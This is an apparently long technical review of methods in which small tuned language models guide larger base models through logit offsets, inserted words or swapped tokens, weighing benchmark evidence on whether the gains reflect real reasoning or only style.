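| Qwen2.5 0.5B, with 0.5B domain model | 3.74 | 3.87 | 4.57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.90 | 6.80 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, with 0.5B domain model | 3.44 | 3.23 | 3.70 |

With the domain model's help, the smallest Qwen2.5 model predicted all three kinds of text better than the 72-billion-weight model did alone. But a model can reach lower perplexity without learning new facts. Clinical notes and legal rulings contain many stock phrases, and learning these improves prediction even if the model can't answer any new medical or legal questions.

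Two examples from Wikipedia text, with a version of GPT-2 as the base model, do involve facts. In a sentence about an actor's co-stars, the base model gave "Jacobi" (for the actor Derek Jacobi) a probability of 0.12%, while the domain model gave it 68.9%. For "1906", the year the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, the probabilities were 1.6% and 98.7%. These examples show that a small model can store such details, but Cao and colleagues don't report how often the combined model answers questions about them correctly.

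### Models with different vocabularies

Mixing, like adding an offset, normally requires a shared vocabulary, which limits the specialist models that a developer can use.

For mixing, Cao and colleagues got around the problem by retraining the parts of their domain model that read and produce tokens, which took 10% of the original training budget. When they combined the retrained model with Llama 3 8B, perplexity on financial news fell from 8.63 to 4.32. On legal text, however, the combination did worse than tuning a small set of weights added to Llama.

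Models also divide words differently, so matching tokens by their spelling would not be enough. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* illustrates this with OLMo 2 1B, which normally treats "world" as a single token. If a prompt stops at "Hello wor", the model gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.05%, because its training data never split the word there. For each possible next byte, the paper's method adds up the probabilities from all valid ways of dividing the text.

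This method let an OLMo pair steer Llama 3.1, but that pair came from general instruction tuning, so the experiment didn't test whether a pair can bring a new domain to a model with a different vocabulary. Another experiment in the paper, closer to a test of factual knowledge, averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small base models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The combination answered 34.7% of Jeopardy questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for the best single model. On questions from Wikidata, a database of facts, it scored 71.9%, compared with 68.9%. It did no better than the best model on TriviaQA. Models with different vocabularies can therefore pool some of their knowledge this way, though the gains are small.

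## Does guidance transfer reasoning ability or only the habit of reasoning step by step?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as GRPO, rewards a model's own answers when a program finds them correct. A small model trained this way is a harder test of the "style only" claim than a chat model, because tone doesn't affect whether a number matches the correct one. If the resulting offset helps a larger model solve competition problems, it must have changed how that model works towards an answer, or at least how it presents the answer to the grader.

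The ability need not be new, though, because this training works only with answers the model already produces. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a batch of eight contains a correct answer about a third of the time. If it never solves the problem, every attempt gets the same score and training cannot favor one over another. Many researchers therefore regard the gains as elicitation, meaning that the trained model checks its work, backtracks from mistakes and writes longer solutions, which the untrained model could already do but rarely did. Others argue that training supplies abilities the model lacked, in which case an offset might transfer them.

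### An offset from reinforcement learning

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, started from the elicitation view that reinforcement learning changes how a model reasons and not what it knows. They reasoned that the change should then look much the same in a small model as in a large one. To test this, they took Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes and versions that other researchers had trained from them by reinforcement learning, with no chat tuning in between. They added the smaller models' offsets to the larger base models at full strength.

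The table shows the percentage of problems the 32-billion-weight model solved. MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition-style problems, and AMC is an American competition with easier problems than AIME. Minerva contains undergraduate science and mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base, 32B | 68.6 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 33.1 | 93.1 |
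| Guided by 1.5B | 73.7 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 25.1 | 36.7 | 93.3 |
| Guided by 7B | 79.0 | 16.4 | 58.4 | 32.0 | 41.7 | 94.4 |
| Guided by 14B | 80.7 | 18.3 | 65.2 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 95.3 |
| Small tuned model alone, 14B | 78.2 | 14.4 | 58.7 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 94.6 |
| Directly tuned, 32B | 81.3 | 27.6 | 69.6 | 33.6 | 44.9 | 95.7 |

Guidance improved every score, and it helped more when the small models were larger. The next table gives the average recovery rate over the six benchmarks, which is Ouyang and colleagues' term for how much of the gap is closed. The last column gives the same measure for the small tuned model alone.

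| Large base model | Source of the offset | Gap closed by guidance | Gap closed by the small tuned model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 14B | 85% | 65% |
| 32B | 7B | 63% | 30% |
| 32B | 1.5B | 27% | Not reported |
| 14B | 7B | 84% | 69% |
| 14B | 1.5B | 37% | Not reported |
| 7B | 1.5B | 45% | Not reported |

(The paper prints a recovery rate of 84% for the 1.5B offset on Minerva, but the scores give 33%, which this average uses.)

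On all six benchmarks, the guided 32B model beats the 14B model that guides it, so the 32B model clearly contributes something. Its lead averages 2.7 points, about half the directly tuned 32B model's 5.3-point lead over the same 14B model. The 1.5B offset closes less of the gap as the large model grows. However, the 1.5B model's developers trained it with a different prompt from the larger models, which may explain some of its weakness.

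These percentages depend heavily on the baseline, especially on AIME. Ouyang and colleagues ran the base models once with greedy decoding but averaged every other score over 32 sampled runs. The 32B base model solved one problem out of 30 (3.3%). In their work on logit arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from the same model and measured 14.6%. With that baseline, guidance by the 14B model would close 28% of the AIME gap instead of 62%.

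Decoding settings can reverse the apparent effect of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights whose AIME score under greedy decoding rose from 10.0% to 26.7% after training. With thinking mode on, so that the model wrote out long reasoning before it answered, the untrained version scored 45.8% and the trained one 22.2%. The book attributes most of the apparent gain to how the grading program extracted answers. A rise from a very low AIME score may therefore reflect answer format as well as reasoning.

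Ouyang and colleagues also steered the plain 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 with an 8-billion-weight pair. Its GSM score rose from 56.1% to 82.2%, but its AIME score rose only from 0% to 2.8%. The 56.1% surely understates what the 70B model could do, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored almost as high with five worked examples in its prompt. Much of the GSM gain therefore probably comes from drawing out ability the 70B model already had. In programming, an offset from a 7B model raised a 14B Qwen model's average over three benchmarks from 62.1% to 66.5%. The Qwen model could already present code for grading, so this smaller gain is harder to attribute to format.

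### Do small and large models learn the same change?

If reinforcement learning changes models of every size in the same way, their offsets should resemble one another. Ouyang and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity. For two offsets *a* and *b*, each a list with one number per token in the vocabulary, it is

cos(a, b) = Σ a(v) · b(v) / ( ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ )

where ‖a‖ is the length of the list treated as an arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two offsets raise and lower the same tokens in the same proportions, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researchers computed it at every position in 50 solutions written by the directly tuned 32B model and took the average. Pairs of sizes with more similar offsets also had higher recovery rates.

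This would be expected if guidance substitutes for the change that direct tuning would have made. But the evidence is a plot of a few pairs from one model family, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Differences in model size alone could also produce the pattern, since models of similar size may resemble each other in many ways unrelated to reasoning.

Cosine similarity is also an awkward measure for logits. Suppose one offset is (2, 0, 0) and another is (0, 2, 0). They favor different tokens, and their similarity is 0. Adding 10 to every entry of both leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the similarity to 0.99. The printed formula does not correct for this. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so an offset can point in the right direction and still be too small to change the chosen token.

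On the directly tuned model's solutions, the 32B base model's first choice matched the next token at 95.2% of positions, which is consistent with other researchers' finding that GRPO shifts only a small share of positions. Guidance raised the match to only 96.4%, removing about a quarter of the disagreements, although it closed up to 95% of the score gap on the same benchmark. The guided model seems to reach correct answers through its own solutions rather than by reproducing the directly tuned model's text, which fits elicitation better than close imitation.

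### Guidance from a model that reasons at length

The models in *RAST* typically write solutions of a few hundred tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the same formula in their method, ThinkLogit, to try to transfer much longer reasoning that includes planning, rechecking and starting again. The small tuned model is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained to imitate long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. This supervised tuning can teach the small model steps it would never have produced on its own.

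They also tested a variant, ThinkLogit-DPO, that first trains the small model to suit the large one. Both models answer the same mathematics problems, and the researchers select the problems that only one model gets right. They then train the small model to prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one, whichever model wrote it. This teaches the small model both to correct the large model's mistakes and to leave its correct work alone.

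The table shows the results in percent, averaged over eight attempts per problem. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH, hardest level | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model, 1.5B | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| Large base, 32B | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
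| ThinkLogit | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| ThinkLogit-DPO | 22.1 | 21.7 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Directly tuned, 32B | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 |

On average, ThinkLogit closed 30% of the gap to a 32B model tuned on the same kind of long solutions. The extra training helped slightly in mathematics, the subject of its training pairs, but not in programming. On AIME 2025, the guided model barely beat the 1.5B model alone, so that result is little evidence that the large model contributed.

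The guided model beat both of its components on all six benchmarks, though. The programming and science results are the most interesting, because the small model scored 8 to 12 points lower than the large one on those benchmarks but still improved it by 5 to 6 points.

The size of the small model could explain the whole difference between ThinkLogit's 30% and the 85% in *RAST*. *RAST* reached 85% with a 14B model, but with a 1.5B model it closed 27% of the gap for the same 32B base model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a reinforcement-learning offset transfers better than one from imitation.

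### Why a weaker guide is informative

In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the small model with one trained with reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem. On AIME 2024, this model scored 13.3% and the 32B base model 14.6%, but the guided model scored 17.5%. On AIME 2025, the three scores were 7.1%, 8.3% and 11.2%.

With guidance, the large model scored higher than either model alone, which suggests that each contributed something the other lacked. If guidance only made the large model answer like the small one, its score should have fallen towards 13.3%. The small model can contribute despite being weak at mathematics because much of that weakness cancels in the subtraction. The changes from tuning can help the large model even if the small model lacks the knowledge to use them well.

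Training on a single problem can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, so the resulting offset is more likely to contain a way of working, or a habit of presenting answers properly, than new techniques.

The gain is very small. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, a rise from 14.6% to 17.5% is a rise from 35 correct answers to 42. Those seven extra answers could easily be luck, and so could the seven extra on AIME 2025. In a third test, guidance raised a large reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 from 45.8% to 47.5%, a gain of four answers, although the small model scored only 30.0%.

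Even a reliable gain over both models would not prove that guidance elicits ability the large model already has. A weak model can have a skill that a strong one lacks, such as catching contradictions in its own output, and two models that fail on different problems can often do better together. One useful control would average the two models' probabilities without subtracting the small untuned model, as *Nudging* did for chat tuning. Another would use an offset from a small model trained on mathematics without long reasoning.

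One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments comes close to that second control. They trained the small model further on the large model's own correct solutions, which are short. The small model got better at solving problems on its own, but the guided model's AMC score fell to 44.7%, below the large base model's 57.2%. The score may have fallen because the small model lost its long style of reasoning.

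ThinkLogit also improved three large models from other families, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and EXAONE 3.5 32B, after the researchers matched the vocabularies by spelling. All three were already instruction-tuned, so the gains are unlikely to come from learning to answer questions. The largest gain was 25.9 points, for EXAONE on MATH-500. However, Li and colleagues found that the same 1.5B reasoning model scored 81.4% on that benchmark by itself. The gains may therefore have come from the small model's existing ability to solve these problems.

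### Longer answers and better answers

A model that writes more has more chances to find its mistakes. If guidance worked only by making answers longer, any other way of lengthening them should help too. Zhang and colleagues forced the instruction-tuned 32B model to continue by replacing the token that would end its answer with "Wait". They used this model because the base model's output was too poor. This brought no further gain in accuracy, and the model often repeated the same conclusion. They also put one long worked solution in the base model's prompt, which made its answers longer but less accurate.

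These controls rule out length alone as the explanation, but they're weaker evidence against elicitation in general. A forced "Wait" comes when the model is about to finish, whether or not it has made a mistake, whereas an offset can make "Wait" more likely just after an error. The prompt also had only one example, and several examples, or ones chosen to suit each problem, might have done better.

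The answer lengths in *RAST* provide better evidence. With the 14B offset, the 32B model's answers became shorter on three of the six benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, one of the three, the average fell from 1,103 tokens to 887 while accuracy rose by 10.4 points. The 1.5B offset produced longer answers than the 14B offset on all six benchmarks, with lower scores. Extra length therefore can't explain these gains, though some of the base model's long answers may have been repetition that guidance stopped.

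Both groups also counted words they associate with trying alternatives, backtracking and checking, and found more of them under guidance. These counts show that habits of expression transferred, but not that those habits improved the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' backtracking list includes "but" and "again", which can appear without a correction.

In one problem, the task was to find the value of a polynomial at 5. The small model answered 100 and the large base model answered 55. The guided model started writing a program, abandoned it as unworkable and tried algebra. It then flagged a fraction it had obtained as doubtful, rechecked a substitution and reached the correct answer, 15. The checking helped here, and neither model had managed it alone.

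The same habit can also get in the way, seemingly because the guided model lacks the insight to direct its reasoning. In a problem about a game with tokens, the model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 among the losing positions. This error hid a simple pattern that repeats every five tokens, so the model went back to working out one position at a time until it ran out of space. In a geometry problem, it set up the right equations but lacked the idea needed to finish, and it derived the same condition again and again for over 1,000 tokens of output.

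Large instruction-tuned models seem to need the habit of reasoning step by step. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), instruction-tuned models lag behind reasoning models in the three behaviors that reasoning training strengthens most, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Guidance from a small reasoning model may therefore help a much larger model, even when the larger one has more mathematical knowledge.

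### Is it enough to start each sentence well?

Li and colleagues take the persistent disagreement between reasoning and ordinary models as evidence that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. They also measured where in a sentence the models disagree. The disagreement rate dropped from about 40% at the first token to 15% a few tokens later, then rose again when the next sentence began. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" often open a sentence, and the rest of the sentence tends to follow from them.

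This suggested a way to save computing power, called following a "reasoning leader". A strong reasoning model writes the start of every sentence, and a smaller, weaker model finishes it. In the version shown below, the 32B reasoning model writes at least 15 tokens and hands over once the smaller model has agreed with it on five tokens in a row.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
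| 32B reasoning model alone | 93.6 | 95.0 | 66.7 |
| 32B leads, 1.5B reasoning model finishes | 93.2 | 92.5 | 66.7 |
| 32B leads, 1.5B chat model finishes | 85.9 | 85.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.5B reasoning model alone | 81.4 | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| 1.5B chat model alone | 49.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 |

Good sentence openings closed most of the gap between the chat model and the reasoning-trained model on MATH500 and AMC, but not on AIME. The two small models are the same size and follow the same leader, but on AIME the combination with the reasoning-trained model solved 20 problems and the one with the chat model solved 6. The leader wrote about 60% of the tokens even in the weaker combination. If reasoning training changed only the phrases that open a sentence, the choice of small model should have mattered much less.

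This supports Li and colleagues' argument, but a 1.5B chat model may be too weak to finish a hard step, whereas a 32B base model might need only the openings. They also tried a setup closer to guidance, in which the 1.5B reasoning model led a 7B chat model. None of the reported combinations beat the better of the two models on any of four benchmarks. ThinkLogit did beat both of its models, which suggests that adding an offset at every token combines the models' strengths better than alternating between them, although ThinkLogit's large model was also much bigger than 7B.

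Another experiment suggests that the opening of the whole solution can matter a great deal. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gave a base model the first few tokens of solutions from a model that kept only the strongest component of the changes from reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the rest itself and did significantly better, which the researchers take as evidence that it could already do the reasoning that followed.

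### Knowing how to reason and knowing when

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the steps of reasoning from the decision to use them. They used a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

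To solve a problem, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. The program adds nothing when both models predict the same next token. When their predictions differ, it uses the reasoning model's internal state to determine the category and adds the matching vector to the base model, which still has to produce the step itself.

Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, this procedure closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. Across four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it closed only 11%. The best-controlled comparison uses the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, because both kinds of training started from that base model and reached similar scores.

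| Model | GSM | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32B | 69.5 | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Base, steered by the reinforcement-learning model | 95.5 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Reinforcement-learning model | 97.2 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Base, steered by the imitation-trained model | 78.4 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
| Imitation-trained model | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation also teaches it new ones. The most effective steering applied to only 5–12% of tokens. It closed about 77% of the gap, compared with 20–28% when the category was chosen at random, and random vectors made the base model worse. The improvement therefore depends on taking a suitable kind of step at a suitable moment, not just on disturbing the model.

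The exact figures may be unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues measured 93.1% on GSM for the same base model, so the 69.5% baseline probably reflects the prompt or a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Against the higher baseline, the 26-point gain on GSM would shrink to about 2 points. The MATH500 result seems more reliable, since Ouyang and colleagues' baseline there was 68.6%. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for imitation may mean their vectors failed to capture what those models learned.

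Even if the base model supplies every step, the timing it gets from the reasoning model is more than style. The reasoning model follows the entire solution and picks the kind of step whenever the two models disagree. Deciding that an argument has gone wrong and that it is time to go back may be the hardest part of solving a problem. A person who knows every technique in a textbook but never which one to use would not count as good at mathematics. An offset can also carry this kind of timing, because the small models reread the text before each token.

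### Could the base model get there by trying more often?

If the base model already has an ability, that ability should sometimes appear when the model makes many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems the model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7B base model with its reinforcement-learning version on MATH500, using models from the same collection as *RAST* and 24 settings for sampling tokens. With up to four attempts each, the base model never matched the trained one. With eight attempts it matched it under 2 settings, and with sixteen under 13. The researchers could reproduce the trained model's pass@*k* curve to within about 3.4 percentage points on average by varying the base model's search method and number of attempts. They interpret much of the gain from training as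 more efficient sampling of solutions that the base model could already reach.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for both answers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually raised a model's score on a single attempt at mathematics problems but lowered its score over 1,024 attempts, as if training had narrowed its choices. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen3's score from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% over 1,024.

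They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search.

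However, a strategy missing from 16 of the base model's answers isn't necessarily new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will contain it. Even 1,024 attempts can't show whether a strategy is new. If training raises the chance of a correct solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%, though the base model could in principle have found the solution. Part of this dispute is about what counts as an ability, since someone who has to rely on a single answer would hardly count one success in 10,000 attempts.

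Given enough attempts, the 32B model guided by the 14B offset matched or beat the directly tuned 32B model on all six of Ouyang and colleagues' benchmarks, and on some it also beat the base model. On AIME 2025, ThinkLogit solved more problems in four attempts than its large base model did in sixteen. But the small reasoning model was already much better than the large one at those problems, so the extra solutions may have come from the small model. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest that guidance may combine knowledge from the different models.

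A more decisive test would start with problems that neither the large base model nor the small tuned model solves in at least a thousand attempts each. If the guided model solved many of them in a few attempts, it would be hard to argue that guidance only makes the model find solutions more often that one of the two models could already produce. *RAST* stopped at 32 attempts and ThinkLogit at 16, which is too few to identify such problems.

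## Can a few shifted tokens make a substantive difference?

A popular argument is that chat tuning changes a model only superficially. The main evidence is the count of shifted tokens. Tuning changes the model's choice at only a few positions (5–7% in the 7-billion-weight models that Lin and colleagues studied), and most of the new tokens are words such as "However" and "Here". *Nudging* starts from a version of this argument and asks whether anyone needs to tune a large model if tuning affects so few of its tokens.

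Both observations may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. How much a changed token matters depends on how it affects the rest of the answer, and counting changed tokens doesn't measure that.

### What a count of shifted tokens misses

Even a small share of positions can add up to a fair number of changes. If 6% of positions shift, a 200-token answer has about 12 shifts. If each position shifted independently, the chance of an answer with no shifts would be 0.94²⁰⁰, or about 4 in a million. The true chance is probably higher because real shifts cluster near the start, but early shifts can also influence more of the answer because more text follows them.

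That matters because the model reads each token it has written before it chooses the next. At any position, the chance of ending with a correct answer is an average over the tokens the model might write there:

P(correct) = Σ p(v) · P(correct | v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the second factor is the probability that the model finishes correctly after writing v. Suppose a base model gets a problem right 70% of the time when it starts by showing its work, and 20% of the time when it starts with a number. If it starts by showing its work only 10% of the time, its accuracy is 25%. Tuning that raises the 10% to 90% brings accuracy to 65%, even if it changes only one token and leaves every later prediction unchanged.

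Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in GPT-3.5's answers. At each position in an answer, they tried the other likely tokens, had the model finish the text many times from each one, and recorded the final answers. For one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the outcomes abruptly shifted to a wrong name, Mia Sara. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were in unexpected places, such as a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who".

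They expected most alternative tokens to change only the surface of a text, and later work fits that expectation. According to *Forking Fast* (2026), the mix of final answers changes smoothly at almost all positions and jumps at a few, sometimes after a single token, though a real jump is hard to tell from noise with few samples.

The agreement figure also overstates what the base model would do on its own, because the model predicts each token from text that already contains the earlier shifts. In a problem from *Nudging*, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many don't. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model answers 21 without any working. When a small chat model supplies "Sure, I'd" and then "So, let's", the base model works through the steps and reaches 17. A rank analysis of the second answer would count most of the working as unshifted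 because the base model wrote it, even though the base model produced no working without those added words.

A count also gives every token equal weight. In a 200-token answer about whether two medicines are safe together, a missing "not" is only half a percent of the tokens, but it makes the answer dangerous. In the pastry problem, the restyled model set out the bill correctly except for one wrong digit, which made the bill wrong. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests whether a token in a correct solution is critical by replacing it with each of the next most likely tokens and having the model continue. The token is critical if every replacement leads to a wrong answer. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) looks for tokens that lead a solution to a wrong answer, such as "owed". Such a word is unlikely to appear in any list of the most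 frequent shifted tokens.

Many tokens can also shift without changing the substance of an answer. A model asked to give the boiling point of water in the voice of a pirate may change nearly every word but still give the same temperature. Similarly, in *The Imitation Game*, supervised tuning shifted many more tokens than reinforcement learning but improved AIME scores far less. Researchers have to change some tokens and check the answers to find out which shifts matter.

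### Inserting words where the base model is unsure

*Nudging* does this with a small tuned model, which supplies a word wherever the large base model is unsure. The method uses the base model's uncertainty to predict where tuning would have changed the text. On GSM, when the base Llama 2 70B gave its top token less than a 10% chance, it disagreed with its Chat version over 90% of the time. A 50% threshold caught more than 80% of shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. If about 7% of positions are shifted, roughly half of the flagged ones would be false alarms.

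The small model, which supplies about 10% of the final tokens in most tests, also determines when the answer ends. Each time it intervenes, it drafts a short continuation. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the program adds the whole draft to the output and stops. The small model therefore sometimes writes the last line, where the arithmetic grading program looks for the result. It also prevents the base model from continuing into a new question.

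The table gives average scores in percent, first with word insertion and then for the directly tuned large model.

| Group | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2 27B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (3 benchmarks) | 60.2 / 58.8 | 81.3 / 90.5 | 42.0 / 23.2 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 / 57.4 | 66.8 / 75.1 | 41.3 / 49.8 |
| Commonsense (5 benchmarks) | 60.5 / 64.1 | 66.8 / 75.8 | 46.9 / 53.4 |
| Letter and coin puzzles (2 benchmarks) | 48.1 / 34.8 | 64.4 / 46.7 | 23.6 / 22.5 |

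Insertion matched or beat direct tuning on the puzzles in all three families and on arithmetic in two. It did worse than direct tuning on the commonsense questions in all three.

The most striking result came from one of the puzzles, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together. The 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 base model solved 6.7% of these puzzles and the small tuned model 4.7%. Together they solved 86.0%, slightly more than the directly tuned model's 82.0%. The small model can hardly have supplied the answers, since it nearly always got them wrong on its own. The few words it changed must instead have supplied a way of approaching the task or presenting the result.

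Across all 11 benchmarks, replacing about 5% of the Gemma base model's tokens closed 93% of the gap to direct tuning. Like other gains measured from a poor zero-shot score (here 12.4%), that figure calls for caution. The small tuned model alone closed 70% of the gap, and Lin and colleagues' three-example prompt closed 76%.

*Nudging* also used small models from other families to supply the words for the Gemma base model, and the results help show what the words contribute.

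| Source of the inserted words | GSM, source alone | GSM, combined | MMLU, source alone | MMLU, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |

On MMLU, it hardly mattered which model supplied the words, as we'd expect if the base model supplied the knowledge. On GSM, the combined scores differed by up to 31 points depending on the source, more than we'd expect if the inserted words were interchangeable pleasantries. Some of the difference may come from bad final lines or stopping too early, but some probably comes from which words the small model inserted and where.

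Within the Gemma family, replacing the smallest tuned model with a larger one helped only marginally, while using a larger base model helped a lot. *Nudging* takes this as a sign that tuning adds only minor abilities.

### Training on the uncertain tokens alone

Uncertain positions also seem to matter most when a model learns to reason. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured uncertainty by entropy:

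H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of solutions to AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at 20%. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "because", "suppose" and "define", while word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest. They call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, though a reader sorting tokens by eye would classify several of these words as style.

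They then trained base models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, computing the updates from only the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the 20% most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

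Leaving 80% of the tokens out of training did not hurt performance and seems to have helped the larger models. When the 8B model was trained only on that 80%, it did much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the other 20%, the tokens where the model is uncertain, account for nearly all of the gain from this kind of training.

The experiment shows which positions carry a useful training signal, but training may also have changed the model's predictions at other positions. All positions share the same weights, so an update computed at "suppose" can alter the prediction for a number three lines later. The 32B model's solutions also became about a quarter longer, which left more room for checking the work. And 20% of a 7,000-token solution is still 1,400 tokens.

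*Sparse but Critical* found that the DAPO recipe changed many of the base model's confident predictions, as well as uncertain ones. A method that intervenes only where the base model is uncertain can't reproduce the changes to confident predictions.

### Swapping tokens between a base model and a tuned one

In its most direct test, *Sparse but Critical* lets one model write and takes single tokens from the other wherever their predictions differ enough. The table shows how many tokens actually changed in an average answer for the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning.

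| Test and training recipe | Who writes most of the answer | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
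| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base model | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | Under 4% |

On AIME 2025, 13 tokens from the trained SimpleRL model raised the base model's score slightly above the trained model's. The rows in which the trained model writes are weaker evidence, because almost any disturbance can spoil a long calculation, while improving one by accident is much harder.

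The Qwen Pilot Team also stopped after a set number of swaps and let the first model finish alone. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, and even the first few helped. The gain therefore builds up over many swaps rather than coming from a single word at the start.

The DAPO rows call for a different interpretation from the SimpleRL rows. A model that supplies 280 tokens, or 7.8% of the answer, and chooses each one based on all the preceding text could write out the main steps of a solution, so the percentage makes its contribution sound smaller than it is.

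Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, ran a similar experiment with a much weaker model generating the answer. They used the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion weights, and a reasoning model with 8 billion weights supplied single tokens where the two disagreed sharply. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they measured disagreement on the base model's own text, so their method catches the errors that the base model makes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

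| Model | GSM | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 0.6B | 29.9 | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| Base, with about 4% of tokens from the 8B model | 56.5 | 10.0 | 29.1 |
| Base, with about 13% of tokens from the 8B model | 80.4 | 32.5 | 52.4 |
| Reasoning model, 0.6B | 81.6 | 9.2 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning model, 8B | 97.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |

With 4% of its tokens replaced, the base model made up 53% of its distance from the reasoning model of the same size. (Shen and colleagues report 91%, because they count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.)

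Which tokens were replaced clearly mattered. Replacing a random 25% of tokens gave an average of 26.4%, and replacing the first 25% of the answer's tokens gave 25.7%, both lower than replacing a well-chosen 4%. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) also found that replacing critical tokens raised accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

Shen and colleagues conclude from these controls that the gain comes from choosing the right positions rather than from borrowing a stronger model's tokens, but the controls don't quite show that. The two models agree at most positions, so most random replacements change nothing, and replacing a random 25% of tokens reaches only about a quarter of the positions that matter. A better control would take the replacement tokens from the 0.6B reasoning model. With tokens from an 8B model, the combined model solved 32.5% of the AIME problems, three and a half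 times the 0.6B reasoning model's score, and some of that probably came from the larger model's knowledge.

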